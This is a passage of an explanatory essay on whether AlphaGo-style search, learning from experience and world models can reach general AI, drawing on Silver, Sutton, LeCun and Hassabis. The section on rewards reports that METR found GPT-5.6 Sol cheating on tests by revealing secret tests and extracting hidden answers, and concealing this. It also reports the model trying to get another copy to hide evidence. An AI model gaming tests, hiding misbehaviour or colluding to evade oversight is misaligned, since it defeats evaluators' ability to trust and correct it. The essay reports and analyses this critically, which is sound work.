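"Hybrid" covers two different designs here. AlphaFold 2 has knowledge of proteins built into its network, but it learns how to use that knowledge from data, like any other network. AlphaEvolve's evaluator, Rosetta and AlphaProof's proof checker are ordinary programs that people wrote, and they do exact work outside the network. These programs support Marcus's argument better than AlphaFold 2 does, because the network depends on them for something it can't reliably do itself. They don't prove that a network could never learn to do it.

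The opposite expectation, that general models will absorb the specialists, fits the "bitter lesson" that the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew in 2019. He argued that methods that use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods with human knowledge built in. So far, general models have only partly absorbed protein science. Two language models with extra scientific training, NatureLM and SciReasoner, passed 15.7% and 13.8% of the generation tasks that Seo and colleagues set, while the general models without tools averaged about 9%. But each passed only 3.3% of the engineering tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with tools did better than both on all three kinds of task. It is also a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that tools will always beat training.

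Google's own decisions don't clearly favour either view. In July 2026 it emerged that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, linked this to the company's focus on Gemini, which might suggest that Gemini had taken over AlphaFold's job. However, Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that many of the staff had moved more than a year earlier and that the public database and prediction server are still running. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, told her that the team had finished what it set out to do.

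Google Cloud will also offer another company's specialist models for drug discovery, materials science and chip-making alongside its own Gemini tools, according to *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for science* (Constantin, 2026).

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, has worked on both kinds of model. He later became a key member of Google's AI coding team, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, as Roy, Love and Metz reported in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic*. Before that announcement, he told Machine Learning Street Talk in an interview that he doesn't "really love the bitter lesson as people try and apply it" and that AlphaFold 2 was the opposite of it.

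Jumper's main evidence is an experiment in which another laboratory retrained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the known protein structures. The retrained model was still more accurate than the first AlphaFold, which had trained on all the data then in use. Jumper concluded that the ideas in AlphaFold 2 helped as much as a hundredfold increase in data. He thinks this matters for language models too, because the supply of internet text is also finite.

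But Jumper doesn't think developers should build in every ability they expect a system to need. Many abilities that people once thought would require their own module, he said, have emerged in language models trained to predict the next token extremely well. He drew a similar lesson from AlphaFold. Removing its famous special treatment of rotation reduced AlphaFold 2's 30-point lead over its predecessor by only about two and a half points. He advises developers to be humble about which things belong in the code and which the network will learn from data.

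Jumper also described an obstacle to absorbing tools into a model. Developers often make up for a model's weaknesses with software around it, for example by letting it write notes and retrieve them later. He said nobody has worked out how to train the benefit of such an external memory into the network so that the model no longer needs the software. He was talking about memory, and absorption may be easier for protein folding. SimpleFold learned much of what AlphaFold 2 can do by training on AlphaFold 2's predictions, although it is also a specialist.

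Some researchers are trying to combine tool use with training. *AgentPLM* (2026) criticises an earlier system, ProtAgent, in which GPT-4 called the structure predictor ESMFold and other tools but could not learn from their results. AgentPLM instead trains a protein language model on whole sequences of tool calls, so that the results change the model's parameters as well as its next answer. AgentPLM is a protein-design model, though, and anyone training a general model this way would also have to keep it from getting worse at other tasks.

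## Whether these techniques are enough for a general system

Hassabis and David Silver both expect AlphaGo's methods to be central to artificial general intelligence, but they disagree about what to combine them with. Hassabis wants to add them to Gemini. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to build a system that learns without human data.

### The argument from parts to generality

Hassabis's version has three parts. Gemini provides a world model, a learned ability to predict how the world will respond to an action. Search and planning techniques from AlphaGo use those predictions to compare courses of action. Specialist tools such as AlphaFold supply answers that the general model can't produce alone. Hassabis thinks the combination will be critical for AGI. In a biology laboratory, for instance, the general model might suggest ten experiments and predict what each would reveal.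 A search would examine the most promising ones further, and AlphaFold would provide the protein structures.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a more ambitious case. They argue that programs such as AlphaZero could discover knowledge for themselves, but only in simulators with an exact score. Language models then gained great breadth from human text and lost much of that ability to discover. Silver and Sutton want to regain it by having agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, which would change today's systems in four ways:

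- An agent would have one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate conversations, and could accept a short-term loss for a long-term goal.
- It would act by operating computers, instruments and machines, as well as by writing to people.
- Its rewards would come from measured results, such as exam marks or carbon dioxide levels, instead of an expert's opinion of its plan.
- It would plan using a world model learned from its own actions, and might come to reason in some form other than human language.

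One proposed example is a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast. Its world model predicts how each suggestion would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and the assistant picks the better one. It then compares the prediction with what happens and corrects the model. MuZero did much the same in Atari games.

Training an agent to maximize a reward is supposed to produce general ability because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world. For example, an agent rewarded only for a shop's profit would have to learn about prices, customers and suppliers. The argument holds only if enough important tasks have a dependable reward, skills learned on those tasks carry over to others, and the system isn't missing any essential part.

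The main evidence in Silver and Sutton's April 2025 essay is AlphaProof, which they say started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Three months later, Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model beat AlphaProof's Olympiad score. Both were language models built on human text and also trained with reinforcement learning, so the results in mathematics so far are better evidence for adding experience to human data than for replacing human data.

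Silver is nevertheless betting that self-learning systems will replace language models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-learning systems to a renewable fuel. Huang and Lin, investors in his company, Ineffable Intelligence, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it plans a "superlearner" that will discover everything from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs without pretraining.

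*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It has since hired three people who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The money shows investors believe in Silver, but the company works in secret, so outsiders can't yet judge its method.

### Rewards outside games

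The rules of Go never give a win to the losing side. Most other checks sometimes accept bad work, and this does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If a model is right with probability $p$, the share of rewarded answers that are actually correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With $f$ at 1%, this gives:

| Model's chance of being right | Rewarded answers that are correct |
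|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The same checker is therefore excellent on easy tasks and nearly useless on very hard ones, where a model would have the most to discover. Training also makes the kinds of wrong answers the checker accepted more common, so $f$ rises above 1%.

For work without an answer key, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model checks. A rubric for medical advice might require the answer to name the likely illness and warn about a drug interaction. This is more precise than asking which of two answers sounds better. But an answer that listed twenty illnesses would probably meet the first requirement, so someone has to anticipate that trick and add a criterion against it. The second model can also misjudge a criterion. DeepSeek used its learned reward for helpfulness only briefly because it had this weakness.

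Automatic tests are harder to fool, but models can still cheat on them. METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model sometimes cheated. METR (2026) counted it as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

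| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same model's same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged, based partly on other test results, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

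METR was evaluating the model, not training it, and did not establish where the cheating came from. But developers train models on the same kind of task. If a developer's checker had counted these attempts as successes, reinforcement learning would have taught the model to cheat more. Software is supposed to be one of the easy cases for verifiable rewards, so the result is a bad sign for fields where checking is harder.

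Silver and Sutton think measurements of the real world can supply rewards almost everywhere. Such rewards solve one problem with human judges, who may reject a good idea because they don't understand it. For example, people who rate a cake after eating it are judging the result, whereas an expert reading the recipe can only guess how it will taste.

A measured result can still be a poor stand-in for the goal. A health assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to a healthy person. Silver and Sutton propose a reward network that combines several measurements according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network over time, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of automatic learning.

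Silver and Sutton argue that this would also correct dangerous goals. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to do so. The system they propose would change its reward when it detected that people were worried, though they concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

This remedy depends on people finding out what the agent is doing. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide the evidence. An agent that hides its misbehaviour keeps its users satisfied and so prevents the correction. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour, but would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

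Real-world rewards are also slow. Silver and Sutton point out that drug trials can't finish overnight, and count this as a safety benefit because it would limit how fast AI could improve itself. But the same delay would slow an agent's learning, which weakens their argument about ability. AlphaGo's self-play stage got results from about 1.3 million games, while a drug trial may take years to produce one result. An agent could practise on its world model's predictions in the meantime, but it would learn the model's mistakes too.

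Reliable ways to check answers already exist for much of mathematics and programming, and these fields are valuable enough to explain why developers spend so much on reinforcement learning. For the techniques to work as well in medicine, teaching or management, developers would need much better ways to judge results, or skills learned in other fields would have to transfer.

### Do skills carry over from games?

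In the SPIRAL experiments, self-play on text games improved mathematics scores, though only slightly in models that could already reason. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested a method closer to AlphaGo Zero's. They trained language models only on records of tree search in board games and then measured their mathematics:

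1. They trained a separate network for each of four games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, using self-play and tree search in the style of MuZero.
2. In thousands of positions, they ran 50 search simulations and recorded the preferred move, the alternatives, likely replies and value estimates.
3. They replayed the recorded lines under the real rules, discarded any that did not work, and turned the rest into written reasoning. They added questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.
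4. The language model wrote its own answer to each question without seeing the search record. A frozen teacher model that could see the record gave probabilities for each next token, and training moved the first model's probabilities towards them.

As in AlphaGo Zero, the last step corrects the model at every point instead of giving it a single assessment at the end. The search stays outside the language model, so this is an example of using specialist systems' outputs as training data.

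The team's control used the same training method and prompts, but took its moves from a fixed program that used hand-written rules and no search. The table gives the average percentage score on six mathematics tests.

| Language model | Before training | Records from the rule-based program | Records from tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
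| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Search in games accounts for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics in the first row, because the other 9.8 also appeared with the rule-based program. As with SPIRAL, some of those 9.8 points may come from a base model learning to format its answers.

Molfetta and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B with long reasoning had little room to improve. That can't explain why Llama gained nothing, since it had the lowest score of all. The records seem to help only some models.

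The training transferred better to other games. The team tested the models on 15 board games that were not in their training. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate rose from 15% to 45% after training on the search records and to 35% after training on the rule-based ones. Qwen3-8B with long reasoning went from 53.7% to 62.7%, compared with 55.8% for the control. Its mathematics hardly changed, so search records can improve play in unfamiliar games without improving a skill less related to games.

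How the model learned from the records also mattered. Training the same Qwen3-8B model to simply imitate the written traces reduced its share of legal moves in new games from 100% to 30.6%. More varied games helped. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on a collection that included variants with changed rules raised its mathematics average to 39.2.

In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Yunfei Xie and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter language model that can also process images and trained it with reinforcement learning on simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The model got better at mathematics problems that included pictures, although the games had contained no equations or worked solutions.

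An older experiment found much weaker transfer, even within a single game. For *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Networks that had practised on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games networks needed to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before they did equally well on new ones. Unlike the language models, these networks had no pretraining. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of a language model's ability to transfer comes from the human data that Silver wants to do without.

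ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests performance in unfamiliar situations more directly. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best score for a leading general model at 0.5% around the games' release in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

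In September 2026, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for the model, each obtained with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

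Even the lower score is far above anything a general model had achieved six months earlier. It is good evidence that today's models can learn a new game as they play it. We can't tell from it how they acquired the ability, because Astra had both pretraining and reinforcement learning and could have practised on similar games. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Small games with a definite end also lack what makes rewards difficult in medicine or management.

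Astra's parameters were presumably the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap between the harnesses came from better handling of earlier information. That change took Astra from failing more than a third of the test to passing nearly all of it. Memory is one of the parts that critics say language models lack.

### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton, who co-wrote the case for learning from experience, doubts that such learning can be built on a language model. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton* and summarised his position afterwards. In Sutton's view, a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next. It also has no goal in the world that would make one response right and another wrong, so it has "no ground truth" to learn from. It stops learning when its training ends, whereas people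 and animals keep learning. He expects that a new architecture that learns continually will make language models obsolete.

Patel replied in a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other, and complementary. The mathematics supports him. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 if it guesses the token $a^*$ that a person actually wrote, and 0 otherwise. The average adjustment under the policy gradient formula is then

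$$\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s) \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

Pretraining makes the same adjustment without the first factor, the model's chance of guessing the token. Both methods therefore adjust the network in the same direction, but pretraining's adjustment is much larger when the model is unlikely to guess right. When an untrained model has one chance in 100,000, as in Patel's "blue" example, pretraining's adjustment is 100,000 times as large. So when someone has already supplied a good answer, imitation is a very efficient kind of reinforcement learning.

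This doesn't address Sutton's complaint that what a person wrote is often the wrong target. But developers can change the target after pretraining. DeepSeek did this by rewarding correct answers, which gave its model a goal and a ground truth, at least in mathematics. So Sutton's point about goals applies more to pretraining than to current models as a whole.

Sutton's point about continual learning is harder to answer. He and Khurram Javed, a former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it. Sutton now estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and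 Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", a view that conflicts with much of the work on self-play for language models.

Sutton's proposed design, OaK, is a reinforcement learning system that plans with a learned world model. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component keeps learning, and the system constantly forms new abstractions from its experience. The system also adjusts a separate learning rate for each parameter, which could in principle let some parameters change quickly while others preserve what the system already knows.

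Preserving old knowledge is the main technical obstacle. When developers train a network on new material, it often loses earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable" using the ideas behind his continual backpropagation algorithm, which resets a small share of the network's least useful units so that the network stays able to learn. But a network that stays able to learn can still forget earlier skills, and nobody has publicly shown that the approach works in a system as broad as a language model.

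Defenders of language models can also argue that continual learning may matter less than Sutton thinks. A model can use anything in its context without changing its parameters, and developers can retrain it every few months. These methods work well for public knowledge, but less well for an assistant that should learn from a year of corrections how one company operates, because developers don't retrain a model for each customer and the model's context is limited.

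### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a proper model of the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that would learn one mainly by observation, for instance from video. It would convert what it sees into a summary and predict only the summary of what comes next. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. To plan, the system would try out sequences of actions in its model and pick the one with the best predicted result.

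MuZero also planned with internal summaries, but it learned them by playing for a score. LeCun instead wants a system to learn most of what it knows before it receives any reward, so he disagrees with Silver about reinforcement learning as well as with Hassabis about language models.

LeCun and colleagues at Meta have tried the idea on robots. In 2025 they described V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how robot arms should pick up objects and put them where a picture showed, even in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The experiment shows that a world model learned mostly from watching video can support planning, though the tasks were short and simple and V-JEPA 2 isn't a general system.

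Hassabis agrees that world models are needed but disagrees with the conclusion. He told Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that he is sure large foundation models will be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question is whether AGI will need other key components. He gave the example of Veo, Google's video generator, which he argued must have learned some intuitive physics to produce realistic scenes of liquids and moving objects. He admitted that its physics isn't completely accurate.

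Veo's realistic videos are only limited evidence that a video model can be used for planning, because a video only has to look right to a viewer, while planning requires predicting what would happen after each of several possible actions. MuZero's predictions were useful because training tied them to actions and their results. Google may be able to train a large video model in the same way, and Hassabis wants robots to use this approach to simulate many possible courses of action. He and LeCun therefore disagree mostly about whether the world model should be developed from a system like Gemini or replace it.

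Results since 2025 count against the strongest form of LeCun's view. Language models have produced new mathematics and learned unfamiliar games, so whatever they lack is not essential for every kind of discovery. But robots need much more knowledge of physical objects than mathematics and small grid-like games require.

### Hassabis's own list

In the same interview, held at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs beyond the existing techniques. He named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He said that scaling up existing ideas might provide these, but that if pressed, he would bet on needing something new.

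He considers AlphaZero and related systems DeepMind's best work on continual learning, because AlphaGo Zero kept building on what it already knew. But he acknowledges that games are much easier than the real world and that it "remains to be seen" whether such methods will generalise. AlphaProof came a little closer when it trained a copy of itself on variants of one problem, though it still relied on Lean's exact checks. An assistant learning from its users would have to decide which of their corrections were right and remember those without losing other skills.

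The argument that a general system needs no new breakthroughs is strongest for memory and planning. OpenAI's context-management features raised Astra's score by 37 points without, as far as outsiders can tell, any new kind of network. Even when METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, its best estimate was that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. That requires some long-term planning, though not on the scale of Hassabis's example of a person who studies for four years to have a better job in ten.

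Continual learning has no comparable workaround yet. Hassabis said nobody had worked out how to change the model itself over time. The Decoder reported that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found his own company, also sees continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. Hassabis, Sutton, Silver and Tworek agree on this despite their different commercial interests, so the gap is probably real.

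Hassabis's requirements for AGI also include original invention. Move 37 was a new strategy within an existing game, but he thinks AGI should be able to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. It is unclear how to reward a system for that. A developer could have programs play each new game and measure how many levels of skill it supports, which might identify games that are hard to master. People would have to play a game for years to decide whether it is elegant or worth a lifetime of study.
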